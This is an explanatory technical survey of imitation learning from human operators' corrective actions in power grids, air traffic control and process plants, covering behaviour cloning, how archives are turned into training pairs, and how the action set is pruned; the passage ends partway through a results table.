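# Imitation learning from human operators' corrective actions in safety-critical control systems

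## What does it mean to learn control from an operator's corrective actions?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from records of an expert doing it. In a safety-critical control system, the expert is an *operator*, the trained person who supervises and adjusts a power grid, an air traffic sector, a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), operators in process plants monitor the process, manage alarms, diagnose faults and carry out control actions. Some of an operator's actions are *corrective actions*, which remove or prevent a dangerous condition in the system. Grid operators call these remedial actions. A model that has learned from many of them should respond to a new situation with the action an experienced operator would have taken.

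### One decision in a control room

Every power line has a thermal limit, the current above which it overheats. A line's loading is its current divided by that limit, so a line with a loading of 0.97 is carrying 97% of what it safely can. Loading can exceed 1 for a while before protection equipment disconnects the line. In the benchmark grid used in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), a line trips after more than three consecutive five-minute steps of overload, or immediately if the current exceeds twice the limit. Its power then flows through other lines, raising their loading, and they may trip in turn. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) describes how such a cascade can disable the whole grid.

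Suppose a dispatcher, who operates a transmission grid, sees a line at 0.96 and rising. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), French dispatchers can ask producers or consumers to change what they put into or take out of the network, or they can change how the lines connect. Changing the connections is usually much cheaper. It needs only circuit breakers that the grid already has, as Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control*, while changing generation or load usually means paying someone.

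Dispatchers change the connections inside substations. A substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and loads attach to. Current passes between things on the same busbar but not between busbars. If everything is on the first busbar and the dispatcher moves one line and one generator to the second, the substation becomes two separate electrical points. Power then takes a different route and, if the dispatcher has chosen well, the flow on the strained line falls even though no power station has changed its output.

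Choosing a good corrective action is the hard part. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from the French transmission company RTE, describes dispatchers who explore solutions mostly by hand, rely on experience to decide what to try, and check their choice in a simulator. They have to check the rest of the network, since relieving one part can overload another, and they also have to check failures that have not happened. Under the "N-1" rule, the grid must stay safe if any single component fails. Suppose line A carries 80 MW of a permitted 100, line B carries 60 MW, and half of B's flow would move to A if B failed. A would then carry 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 110 MW, so the dispatcher has a problem to solve even though nothing is overloaded yet.

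Timing matters as well. Marot and colleagues describe a scenario in which, at 7:00, an operator sees two possible incidents in the forecast. An incident in the first area might occur at 9:00, and three actions could deal with it afterwards. An incident in the second area might occur at 8:30, but only a preventive action would help, and the operator has a couple of minutes to start it. By 8:00, a new simulation shows that the problem in the first area has gone away. Waiting was the right decision for that area, and a record of the morning should count it as a correct decision.

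### From decisions to training data

To learn from such decisions, a computer needs them in a fixed form. The *state* is the model's input, a description of the system at one moment. For a power grid, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) builds the state from the power that generators inject and loads draw, how the lines connect, and the resulting flows. The *action* is what the operator does in that state, including doing nothing. A state and its action form a *state-action pair*, which is one training example, and a *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of these pairs.

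A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. An experienced dispatcher has a policy in this sense, though nobody can write it out. The simplest and most widely used way to copy a policy, according to Foster, Block and Misra (2024) in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, is *behaviour cloning*. This is ordinary supervised learning in which the model learns to predict the expert's action from the state.

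The training objective follows from a simple question, which Santana (2025) works through in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*: how probable are the recorded actions if the model's policy is the one in charge? Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. If one treats the M recorded pairs as independent, the probability of all the recorded actions is the product of the M separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Dividing by M gives the behaviour cloning loss:

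L = −(1/M) · Σ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ), summed over the recorded pairs j = 1, …, M

With natural logarithms, a pair adds 0.11 to the sum if the policy assigned the operator's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it assigned a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average.

That form suits a list of separate actions, such as substation configurations. When the action is a quantity, such as how many megawatts to add at a generator, the usual loss is the mean squared error, the average of ‖aⱼ − μ(sⱼ)‖², where μ(s) is the model's predicted action. The two losses behave differently when experts disagree. If half the dispatchers in some state raise a generator by 50 MW and the other half lower it by 50 MW, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a change of zero, which none of them chose. A policy over separate actions can keep both options.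 *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a wheeled robot that can pass a pedestrian on either side. It divides the robot's turning speed into left, straight and right, and has the model predict an exact value within each.

Neither formula includes whether the line cooled down. The loss measures agreement with the operator and weights every recorded pair equally, however much depended on it. The goal is a good outcome, so Foster and colleagues judge a copied policy by how far its expected reward falls short of the expert's, on a reward that the learner never sees. They don't assume that the expert is optimal, so a faithful copy can still reproduce an operator's bad habits. The independence assumption also leaves out the effect of each action on the next state when the policy is in use, which is how small copying errors compound.

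### Correcting the plant and correcting the model

In this field, "correction" can mean changing the state of the controlled system, as when a dispatcher splits a substation to correct the grid, or overriding a learned policy, as when an operator takes control from the policy running the system (called a *takeover* here). The two meanings are easy to confuse when comparing results across the field.

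Operators produce different data when they run the plant themselves than when they take over from a model. Records of operators running the plant contain the states that competent human control leads to, with an action (often "do nothing") for every moment. In takeover records, the model's behaviour produced the states up to the handover, some of which may be states that no competent operator would have allowed, and human actions appear only from the handover onward. Foster and colleagues draw a related distinction between offline imitation, which uses logged expert behaviour, and online imitation, in which the learner runs and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches. Takeovers resemble online imitation, but far fewer of the states are labelled.

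Some data sets fall between the two. In the robot study by Han and colleagues, a conventional path-following controller drove the robot around a university campus and a person overrode it when necessary. Of the 11 hours they collected, 73% show the controller following its path, so most of the "expert" behaviour came from the controller when the person saw no reason to override it.

For grids and plants, the operators' own records are the realistic starting point. Learning from takeovers requires a learned policy that already runs the system, and even tools that only advise operators are new to control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes transmission companies' deployment of these advisory tools as still in its infancy.

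### Recommending and acting

A copied policy can suggest an action to a person or carry it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who cover grids, railways and air traffic, distinguish three arrangements. In one, the AI system informs and advises while the human carries out every action. In another, both can decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing. In the last, the system acts by itself and hands control back when there is a fault. Their example of the advisory arrangement is GridOptions, a tool in use in a transmission company's control room. It offers operators several plans against congestion up to 24 hours ahead, and the operators implement what they choose. (GridOptions finds its plans by optimisation, so it is a precedent for the advisory role and no evidence about imitation.)

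The distinction between advising operators and acting autonomously dates back to at least 2018, when *The Concept of the Deep Learning-Based System "Artificial Dispatcher"* described an advisor mode and a mode in which the system carries out control actions without operator verification. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that produces recommendations in under three seconds and leaves the final decision to the operator, to preserve human control and accountability.

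The most detailed plan for a model that copies dispatchers is also advisory. In *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) proposed a system in which standard tools first detect a security problem. A model trained on past decisions then predicts which substation is worth changing, and a fast approximation screens the possible changes there. An accurate simulator tests any promising candidate before a dispatcher sees it. If the search finds nothing, the dispatcher still learns that changing this substation probably won't solve the problem. The dispatcher can take control at any point.

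With those checks in place, a bad proposal mostly wastes time. When a model acts directly, a bad action changes the grid, and the model must then operate under the conditions it has created. Still, human checking can become less reliable over time. Marot and colleagues warn that operators may rely on persuasive recommendations until they lose their own expertise, which could be catastrophic when the system fails. Imitation learning would also suffer, because the next model would be trained on records of these less skilled operators' actions.

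### Why copy operators at all?

One could instead write down what counts as a good action and have a computer search for it. Donnot and colleagues state the dispatcher's task in just this way. Let r be a change in generation or load with cost R(r), and τ a change in connections with cost T(τ). The task is then to

minimise R(r) + T(τ), subject to the grid being secure after r and τ

They then give reasons for learning from dispatchers instead. One is that staff are more likely to trust proposals based on what they have done before, and can check those proposals with the tools they already use. Marot and colleagues similarly argue that optimisation tools gain limited acceptance because they neglect operators' experience and preferred way of thinking. Neither paper measured these effects on acceptance, but the claims are plausible judgements from people who work at a grid company.

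The more interesting reason is unwritten constraints. Dispatchers may know that a certain breaker is in bad shape and so rarely touch it. In principle the cost T could include wear, but somebody would have to put a number on it and keep it current in a central database, for a grid with more than 30,000 breakers. The records already show that dispatchers avoid the breaker, so a model that copies them would tend to avoid it too. (It would presumably go on avoiding it for some time after a repair.)

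Copying may also pass on experience. An operator can take months to learn an unfamiliar part of the grid, and a model trained on everyone's decisions could show one dispatcher's solution to another. Donnot and colleagues expected all of these benefits but had not yet trained such a model when they wrote. They had only begun extracting suitable actions from French grid records.

Following a written objective too closely can also cause problems. In the benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, a simulated attacker disconnects lines, but an attack is void if one of the region's attackable lines is already out of service. Their controller therefore deliberately keeps some lines disconnected. This cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 over 764 test runs and raised completed runs from 679 to 706. On a real grid, it would mean giving up spare capacity, which they note a different attacker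 could exploit.

The two main alternatives to imitation are *reinforcement learning* and *optimisation*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from a numerical reward. It can discover behaviour that no expert has shown, but someone has to design the reward, and Foster and colleagues note that demonstrating the right behaviour is often easier. Optimisation uses a mathematical model of the system to compute each action when it is needed. It is a strong alternative even without a learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues combined it with short simulations and kept the grid running through 189 of 208 final test scenarios, making 99% of decisions in under 0.77 seconds. The methods can also be combined. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) describes a policy that first imitates an optimiser's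 solutions and then improves through reinforcement learning.

In that last case the "expert" is a program, as it is in much of the work on grids. De Jong and colleagues trained a network on the choices of rule-based agents. The more careful of these agents takes about 4.7 seconds per decision, while the network takes less than a thousandth of a second. Copying a program can make decisions faster, but it can't teach the network about the worn breaker, because the program had no information about it. Such results therefore do little to test the argument for learning from people.

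Operators' records are mostly routine. Even on a test grid whose designers set the line limits to produce overloads, Marot and colleagues found overloads only about 3% of the time when the controller did nothing. Emergencies are rarer still, so the model has the fewest examples of situations in which the usual action is wrong and a mistake has serious consequences.

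## How are operators' records turned into states and actions?

Behaviour cloning needs pairs of states and actions, and control rooms don't keep their records in that form. An archive usually shows what changed and when, but seldom why. Someone may have opened a breaker to relieve a strained line, to prepare for maintenance, or to check that the breaker still worked. Only relieving the line is a corrective action. A model trained on every breaker operation would also learn to imitate operations whose reasons don't appear in the state.

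Researchers have mostly treated an operator's action as corrective if the system would have become unsafe without it.

### Remedial actions in the French grid's archive

Donnot and colleagues used RTE's archive, which records the state of the French high-voltage grid every five minutes. Their data, from November 2011 to August 2016, consist of about 485,000 snapshots of more than 11,000 lines. Each snapshot contains the *injections* (the power that generators put in and loads take out), the connections and the voltages, from which a simulator can compute the flows. The snapshots don't record why a change was made, and many changes have nothing to do with security. Donnot and colleagues contrast this with the game of Go, where every move is an attempt to win and the program AlphaGo first learned by imitating expert players.

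Their method compares a snapshot at time t with a later one at t + h:

1. Freeze the connections as they were at t, impose the injections recorded at t + h, and simulate the flows. The result is the grid that would have existed if nobody had changed the connections. If a line in it is over its limit, a change between t and t + h may have prevented the overload.
2. List the changes in connections between the two snapshots and try them on the simulated grid. Keep the smallest change that removes the overload.

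Write g̃ for the simulated grid, τ for a change, and S(g) for the set of security problems in a grid g. The method keeps τ as a remedy for problem s when

s ∈ S(g̃) and s ∉ S(g̃ with τ applied)

The training pair then has g̃ and its problem s as the state, and τ as the action.

Suppose demand rises between 17:00 and 18:00. In that hour, a dispatcher splits substation X and a crew tests a breaker at substation Y. The 18:00 snapshot shows a line at 88% of its limit. With the 17:00 connections and the 18:00 demand, the simulated load on that line is 103% of its limit. Splitting X in the simulation lowers the load to 88%, while operating the breaker at Y leaves it at 103%. The split at X therefore becomes a training example, and the breaker test is excluded.

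To keep the computation manageable, Donnot and colleagues ran this on only the first six months of 2012, with 26 values of h between five minutes and 24 hours. They tried changes one at a time, since security rarely requires dispatchers to act on several substations. They also replaced the N-1 rule, which would have needed about 10,000 times more computation, with a simpler test that every line must stay below 95% of its thermal limit. This test probably missed many preventive actions, since a line that would overload only if its neighbour failed can pass it.

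The run produced 1,163,940 simulated grids, of which 81,476 were unsafe. A single recorded change cured 17,587 of the unsafe ones. Among these cures there were 3,266 distinct actions, or roughly five examples per action. Even that figure is generous, because the examples overlap. With h set to one hour, a change at 10:02 falls between t and t + h for twelve different starting snapshots, so one decision can produce a dozen nearly identical examples. (On the other hand, Donnot and colleagues count a change that relieves two different lines as two actions, so the number of distinct switching operations is somewhat smaller than 3,266.)

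Nearly four fifths of the unsafe grids could not be made safe by a single change. Some may have needed several changes. Others may be artefacts of a long interval h, since combining peak-hour injections with the connections from the quietest hour often produces a grid for which the simulator finds no solution. The interval has to be long enough to catch the dispatcher's action but short enough that the simulated grid could really have occurred.

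The states in these pairs are grids that never existed, because an operator's action prevented them. Using them is reasonable in that a dispatcher who acts early is responding to a future state, but the dispatcher had only a forecast of that state, while the method uses the demand that actually arrived. If a dispatcher prepared for a surge that never came, the simulation shows no danger and the method drops the action from the data, even if it was sensible at the time. The method also keeps maintenance operations that happened to relieve a line. It can establish that a change was enough to remove an overload, but not why the dispatcher made it. It also checks only that overload, so it could accept a change that moved the problem to another line.

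Donnot and colleagues trained a network to predict power flows, but did not go on to evaluate one that imitates dispatchers. On standard test grids with 30 and 118 connection points, the network's average errors in the line currents were 1.2% and 2.3%, and it ran about 80 and 450 times faster than the simulator. That could make the N-1 check fast enough to use when labelling old records, although the network they tested could handle only disconnected lines, not split substations.

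Outsiders still can't easily repeat the exercise. LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy programme, hosts an open data set of the French grid's connections for 2021 to 2023 at five-minute steps, but the data set contains no injections or power flows. The project intends to supply synthetic injections, which would allow simulations, but the simulated overloads would not be the ones dispatchers were responding to.

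### The same test on flight tracks

In air traffic control, the counterpart to an overload is a *conflict*, a predicted loss of the required separation between two aircraft. In upper airspace, that separation is 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B, so tracks are easy to collect, but the broadcasts don't include the controller's instructions. *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data* (Gaume, Olive and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies a "what if" test to the tracks alone.

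Gaume and colleagues combined flight plans with four weeks of traffic data from the summer of 2022, covering 78,316 flights above 20,000 feet near Bordeaux. A flight plan lists the points that an aircraft should pass. Aircraft often leave the planned line to skip some of these points as a shortcut, so the researchers counted a deviation only if an aircraft at a steady altitude spent some time heading towards none of the points in its plan. They found 4,950 deviations of this kind.

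For each deviation, they worked out the path the aircraft would otherwise have taken. This hypothetical path continued to the point the aircraft was already heading for and then followed the plan, at constant altitude and at the average speed of the previous 20 minutes. They counted a deviation as resolving a conflict if the hypothetical path came within a chosen distance of another aircraft and the real path stayed farther than that from all other aircraft.

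Controllers add a margin of their own to the obvious threshold of 5 nautical miles, so Gaume and colleagues looked for a better value in the data. An aircraft that deviates for an unrelated reason is as likely to end up closer to its neighbour as further away, so the median change in separation for such deviations should be about zero. The median was positive when the imagined path came within 8 nautical miles of the other aircraft, and about zero beyond that. An 8-mile threshold left 2,352 of the original 4,950 deviations. On average, the imagined paths came within 4.6 miles of the other aircraft and the real ones within 8.4.

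A looser threshold of 15 miles keeps 3,038 deviations. Most of the additional 686 are probably coincidences, because about half of all unrelated deviations will increase the separation by chance. But the stricter threshold drops cases in which a cautious controller reacted to a more distant pass. Gaume and colleagues warn that a model of controllers' uncertainty built from the remaining cases would therefore tend to underestimate it.

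Gaume and colleagues validated the method only lightly. They inspected plots of 100 results from one day and judged that all seemed to involve a conflict. Six of the flights formed three pairs in which an aircraft had deviated twice to avoid the same neighbour. No controller confirmed the labels, and because they inspected only the cases the method accepted, they couldn't tell how many real ones it missed. The method doesn't cover changes of speed or altitude, so it missed those actions entirely.

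The test is also weaker on aircraft tracks than on a power grid. The flows on a grid follow from physics once the injections and connections are known, while the imagined path of an aircraft depends on an assumption about what the pilot would have done. In the summary of a later thesis, *Extracting Lateral Deconfliction Manoeuvres and Uncertainty Parameters*, Gaume (2025) describes using the catalogue to estimate controllers' implicit safety margins, and again notes that the tracks show neither the cause of a deviation nor when the decision behind it was made.

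### Matching controllers' instructions to radar tracks

Some air navigation systems log controllers' actions. Bastas and Vouros (2022), in *Data-driven prediction of Air Traffic Controllers reactions to resolving conflicts*, used Spanish radar tracks from 2017, with a point about every five seconds, and a separate list of controllers' conflict-resolution actions. They matched an action to a track if the callsign, departure airport and destination airport agreed and the action's timestamp fell within the flight. They then assigned the action to the track point nearest in time.

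The records give the action but not what the controller saw, so Bastas and Vouros had to reconstruct the conflict. At every point they projected the aircraft forward along 441 possible continuations, combining 21 options for course with 21 for speed (20 typical changes plus no change in each case). They treated another aircraft as being in conflict if, among other conditions, the two tracks would cross within 20 minutes, the aircraft would pass within 15 nautical miles of each other, and their altitudes differed by less than the vertical minimum. The 15 miles allow for the controller's margin and for errors in the reconstruction. When a recorded action had no detectable conflict in the 70 seconds before it, they removed the flight. This makes the data cleaner but also discards any action that a controller took for a reason the reconstruction doesn't cover.

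Each point then received one of three labels:

- no conflict, and no action
- a conflict, and an action
- a conflict, but no action

A typical flight had 700 track points and only one action, so a model that never acted would match the controller's behaviour at 699 of them. To reduce this extreme class imbalance, Bastas and Vouros relabelled the points in the 250 seconds before each action as "conflict, action", except those at which no conflict was visible. They kept one in six of all the other points, or one every 30 seconds. If the conflict was visible throughout the 250 seconds, a 700-point flight would end up with about 50 "action" points and 108 others, raising the share of "action" points from 0.14% to roughly a third.

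They ran the method in two settings. In one, the model considered only aircraft in the same control sector, which left 255 flights with 344 actions. In the other, it considered aircraft across a wide area around the flight, regardless of sector, which left 668 flights with 791 actions. The model uses one network to predict the label and another to predict what kind of action follows. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted cases that were right) with recall (the share of real cases the model found), with 1 being a perfect score.

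| | Wide area (791 actions) | One sector (344 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| F1, conflict and action | 0.956 | 0.873 |
| F1, conflict but no action | 0.954 | 0.835 |
| F1, instruction to fly direct to a waypoint | 0.656 | 0.384 |
| Actions in the test set that the model missed completely | 3.8% | 7.6% |

So the model predicted fairly well when a controller would act, but was rather poor at predicting what the controller would do. Its F1 score for speed changes in the wide-area setting was only 0.588. Its score for "no conflict" was 1.000 in both settings, but this is weak evidence of predictive ability, because the conflict detector that produced the label also produced the model's inputs.

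Because controllers may react to the same situation at different moments, Bastas and Vouros also report a more lenient score. It penalises a mistimed action lightly if it is within about 20 seconds of a labelled one, and almost fully beyond 70 seconds. With this score, the results for "conflict and action" rise to 0.985 and 0.945.

These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the model receives the previous point's label as an input, which makes most of a 250-second block easy to predict once the block has begun. The test also doesn't measure how often the model would intervene on a flight that needed no action, since every flight in the data contained at least one. A simpler version with only the first network had lower F1 scores but completely missed about half as many actions (2.0% versus 3.8%), so it might well be preferable for a safety-critical system.

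### Seeing a problem and waiting

The label "conflict, but no action" distinguishes a developing conflict that the controller has chosen to watch from an empty sky. With only "act" and "don't act", both would get the same label. Bastas and Vouros separated the two cases because controllers tolerate some conflicts for a while and assess how serious they are before reacting. Grid dispatchers do the same when they wait for a new forecast before acting.

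Every state-action pair in the data set from the French grid contains a change, so a model trained on it could learn which change to make but not when to leave the grid alone. A model that ran the grid itself would also need examples of waiting. The gap is less serious for Donnot and colleagues, who planned to consult their model only after a standard tool had found a security problem.

These examples are hard to label because nobody recorded whether the controller had noticed the conflict. "Conflict, but no action" may mean that the controller was watching the conflict, had missed it, or had dealt with it by moving the other aircraft, or that a pass at 12 miles was no cause for concern. The 250-second relabelling also labels points up to four minutes before an instruction as "action", even though the controller may have been waiting on purpose.

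The same problem occurs just after an instruction. Once the controller has acted, the label returns to "no action", but the conflict remains visible until the pilot begins to turn. Bastas and Vouros found that their model often predicted an action at these points. Including recent instructions in the state would distinguish conflicts the controller has not yet acted on from those already addressed, though a model that sees past actions may learn to repeat them instead of responding to the traffic.

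### Getting the timing right

The state in a training pair has to come from before the decision. Suppose a dispatcher splits a substation at 10:02 to relieve an overloaded line, and the archive has snapshots at 10:00 and 10:05. By 10:05 the overload is gone, so a model trained on that snapshot would learn to split substations when nothing is wrong. The 10:00 snapshot is safer, but it doesn't show the event the dispatcher was responding to if, for example, lightning struck a line at 10:01.

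In air traffic control, the instruction and its effect are in different records. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures* (2026) takes the intended action from the radio exchange and the aircraft's behaviour from surveillance. Standard operational systems don't align the two sources, according to *V2TATC* (2026), which trains a model to match voice transmissions with the tracks they refer to.

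The delay between a controller's command and the aircraft's manoeuvre varies a good deal. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction*, Tan (2025) took transcribed commands with their start times and searched the flight tracks for the moment when a steady altitude, speed or heading began to change. Tan matched each command to the nearest manoeuvre by the same aircraft, then trained a model to predict the delay from the traffic, the weather, the aircraft's recent path and other inputs. The version that explained the most variation in the delay accounted for 27% of it, and its predictions were off by 8.7 seconds on average. Some manoeuvres began before the controller had finished speaking. Tan also had to leave out compound and conditional commands, such as an instruction to turn after passing a certain point, for which the delay would probably be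 least regular.

Estimating the time of a decision from the manoeuvre that followed is a poor substitute for a logged instruction, because small timing errors can matter. With radar points every five seconds, an error of nine seconds can place an action before a change in the traffic when it really came after, or the reverse. The same error makes no difference in a grid archive with five-minute steps.

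Another option is to train the model to predict something less exact. Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, predict how many instructions a controller will give in the next ten minutes, both in total and for each aircraft. Their records come from three months of 2019 in one busy sector over southern England and contain 46,570 flights and 116,614 instructions. Even the count is a noisy target, because different sequences of instructions can resolve the same situation safely. They therefore train the model to predict the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile instead of a single number.

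That data set has well over a hundred times as many actions as the larger one from Spain, partly because the two differ in coverage and partly because the groups counted different instructions. Henderson and colleagues count all instructions that affect an aircraft's path, speed or altitude, including routine climbs and descents. Bastas and Vouros needed instructions that resolved conflicts, which are far less common.

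### Alarm logs and audit trails in plants

Process plants record operators' actions more directly. Their control systems keep an *audit trail*, a log of every setpoint change, every valve an operator opens or closes, and every equipment start or stop. *Managing the unexpected* points out that plants store these manual interventions but rarely analyse them, partly because of how they record the data.

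One obstacle is the volume of data. In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues at the engineering company ABB used six months of data from a medium-sized power plant, which logs 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year. Another obstacle is that one intervention can last for hours and produce many entries, with nothing to mark where it begins or ends. The researchers group entries that are close together in time and separated from the rest by a gap. Requiring a longer gap merges separate interventions, and they were still working on the best length.

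To find the cause of an intervention, the method compares the signals involved just before it began with their normal values. Any signal that differs by more than a set threshold becomes a candidate. The method then clusters similar interventions and extracts the most frequent steps as a guide for operators, which an expert checks before use. The signal comparison gives weaker evidence of cause than the simulation of the French grid. An abnormal temperature may have caused the intervention or been a side effect of the real cause, and the method has no simulator to show what would have happened without the operator. Removing the less frequent steps is also risky in an emergency guide, because steps needed only in emergencies will be infrequent.

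Alarms give a clearer starting point. In *Simultaneous Process Mining of Process Events and Operator Actions for Alarm Management*, Bántay, Dörgö and colleagues convert a control system's event history into a log that links the start and end of each alarm with the operator actions it triggered. The alarm is a likely reason for each action, and whether the alarm ends is a rough measure of whether the action worked, though an alarm can also end without the operator's help.

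### What the operator knew and the log lacks

Operators act on telephone calls, forecasts, conversations with colleagues and their knowledge of the equipment, little of which is recorded in the log. A model trained on the log can't learn to respond to the missing information, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't help.

To see why, let u stand for the missing information and π_E for the operator's policy. The operator's action depends on both s and u, but the model receives only s. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning would learn the average over everything that u might have been:

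π(a|s) = Σ p(u|s) · π_E(a|s, u), summed over the possible values of u

Suppose that in a certain state dispatchers act when a neighbouring control room phones with a warning, but not otherwise, and that it phones 30% of the time. A model whose state leaves out these calls will give the action a probability of 0.3 whether or not there was one. If it always chooses the most probable action, it will never act in that state.

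Copying operators' actions can capture their unwritten knowledge only if that knowledge leaves a pattern in the data, as a lasting habit of avoiding a worn breaker does. A call that changes a single decision leaves no such pattern.

Some of the missing information can be recovered. The data set used by Henderson and colleagues includes agreements between controllers in neighbouring sectors about individual aircraft, which can explain an instruction that looks unnecessary on radar. A grid company could archive each forecast as it stood at the time and include it in the state, so the model would learn from what the dispatcher expected rather than what later happened.

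Operators' written notes are another possible source. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Plant Asset Reliability and Availability Through AI-Driven Analysis of Operator Logs*, used language-processing methods to find equipment events in the logs of nuclear plants. Their best method reached F1 scores of 92.2% for start-ups, 86.0% for shutdowns and 80.4% for failures, against 66.6% for random guessing. It did better than generative AI, but they submitted the paper in September 2024 and current language models are much stronger. The main difficulty they report is that the entries are very short, which a better model would not change. An entry that mentions only a pump's shutdown can help to date an action, but it does not include the reason for that action.

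### Which responses are worth copying

Even a corrective action with a known cause may have been a bad one. The simplest filter is to keep an action only if the problem went away. *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response* (Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar filter to 26,473 alarm records from an ammonia plant. It marked an operator's acknowledgement of an alarm as inadequate if the same instrument or control function raised another alarm within 30 minutes, and found 119 such cases. The purpose was to warn operators about alarms that were likely to return, but the same labels could be used to remove poor examples from a training set.

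The model classified 99.5% of the test events correctly but found only 2 of the 41 inadequate responses. It also raised two false alarms, so it made 41 errors in total, as many as if it had never predicted an inadequate response. By default, it flagged an event when the predicted probability of an inadequate response was above 0.5. Lowering this threshold to 0.012 raised the share of inadequate responses it found from 4.9% to about 90%, and about one flag in three was correct. That may be good enough for choosing which records an expert should review, but not for deleting records automatically.

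The label is questionable. Acknowledging an alarm shows that the operator has seen it, but any corrective action may be elsewhere in the log. Most of the alarms also came from a period around a total power outage that forced an emergency shutdown, when the rate often exceeded 1,000 alarms a day. In those conditions, an alarm may well return within half an hour even after a good response.

The simulator experiment in *Managing the unexpected* suggests roughly how much data an outcome filter would remove. Ninety-two participants, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, in four groups with different kinds of support. In the easiest scenario, each group's estimated chance of success was 98% or 99%. In the hardest, in which the reactor could overheat during a flood of alarms, it ranged from 22% to 52%. These estimates imply that about 32 of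 the 92 runs of the hardest scenario succeeded. Keeping only successful runs would therefore discard about two thirds of the examples of the hardest fault but almost none of the easiest.

Experienced operators would presumably do better than students, but the filter would still remove the most data from the situations with the fewest examples. A failed run can also contain several good decisions before the one that caused the failure, or no bad decision at all if the situation was already unrecoverable. An expert could keep the good decisions by judging each action on what the operator could have known at the time. This takes many hours of skilled work, but emergencies are rare, so reviewing all of them by hand may be feasible.

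## How is the model kept to acceptable actions?

The behaviour cloning loss does not stop a model from proposing an action that no operator would consider. A network trained on dispatchers' switching can still output breaker positions that disconnect a power station from the grid, or choose a substation where a crew is working. Designers add limits before training, inside the model, and after it makes a prediction. Most measurements of how well these limits work come from simulated power grids.

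### Drawing up the action set

The simplest way to limit the model is to give the network one output for each action on a fixed list, so that it can't choose anything else. The 3,266 remedies that Donnot and colleagues found in the French archive could serve as that list.

On test grids, researchers more often start from everything that is physically possible and remove what is useless or harmful. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give the arithmetic. A substation with k elements and two busbars has 2ᵏ arrangements. Half of these are duplicates, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Some of the rest put a generator, load or battery on a busbar without any line, which cuts it off. If n of the k elements are not lines, the number of useful arrangements is

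2ᵏ⁻¹ − (2ⁿ − 1)

A substation with four lines, one generator and one load has 64 arrangements, or 32 without the duplicates. The least strict rule removes the three that isolate the generator, the load or both, leaving 29. A stricter rule also removes the four in which a line is alone on a busbar, leaving 25. The strictest rule requires at least two lines on every busbar in use, so that losing one line doesn't isolate whatever else is connected there. It leaves 13. These rules are still used on small grids, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) compares all three on a grid with 14 substations.

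On larger grids, the rules barely reduce the number of possible actions. A test grid with 36 substations has 66,810 possible substation actions, and the strictest rule still leaves 65,985. The number of configurations doubles with each element added to a substation, and Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) note in *RL2Grid* that a single substation can have more than 65,000.

Designers prune the set of actions by running an expert program through many simulated scenarios, counting how often it picks each action, and keeping the most frequent ones. The solutions that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed generally kept between 0.3% and 2.8% of the substation actions on the two larger test grids. With human records, the equivalent would be to keep every action that operators took at least a minimum number of times.

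*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) restricts the model much further by allowing it only to do nothing or disconnect one line. These limits are easy to understand, but they exclude every substation split, including those that would relieve a line without taking another out of service.

### What pruning by frequency can delete

How often operators use an action is a poor measure of its importance. Suppose a record contains 100,000 corrective actions, and the designer drops any action used fewer than 20 times from the model's list of possible actions. This would remove a switching operation that was used only three times, even if it prevented a blackout each time. Later training could not restore the operation because the model would have no output for it. The three emergency examples would also have to be removed from the training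 data because their correct answer would no longer be on the list.

An experiment by van der Sar and colleagues suggests that this risk is real. They ran a greedy controller, which simulates every action and takes the one that leaves the lowest maximum loading, on the 14-substation grid with all 178 actions available. It used 90 different actions in undisturbed runs and 115 when a simulated opponent disconnected lines, even though the runs with an opponent were less than a tenth as long on average. At least 25 actions therefore appeared only under attack, and a count over the undisturbed runs would have missed them.

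They also tested smaller sets. The table gives the share of time steps that the greedy controller survived.

| Actions available | No line attacks | With line attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 9.6% |
| 133 | 100% | 9.0% |
| 73 | 99.7% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 9.9% |

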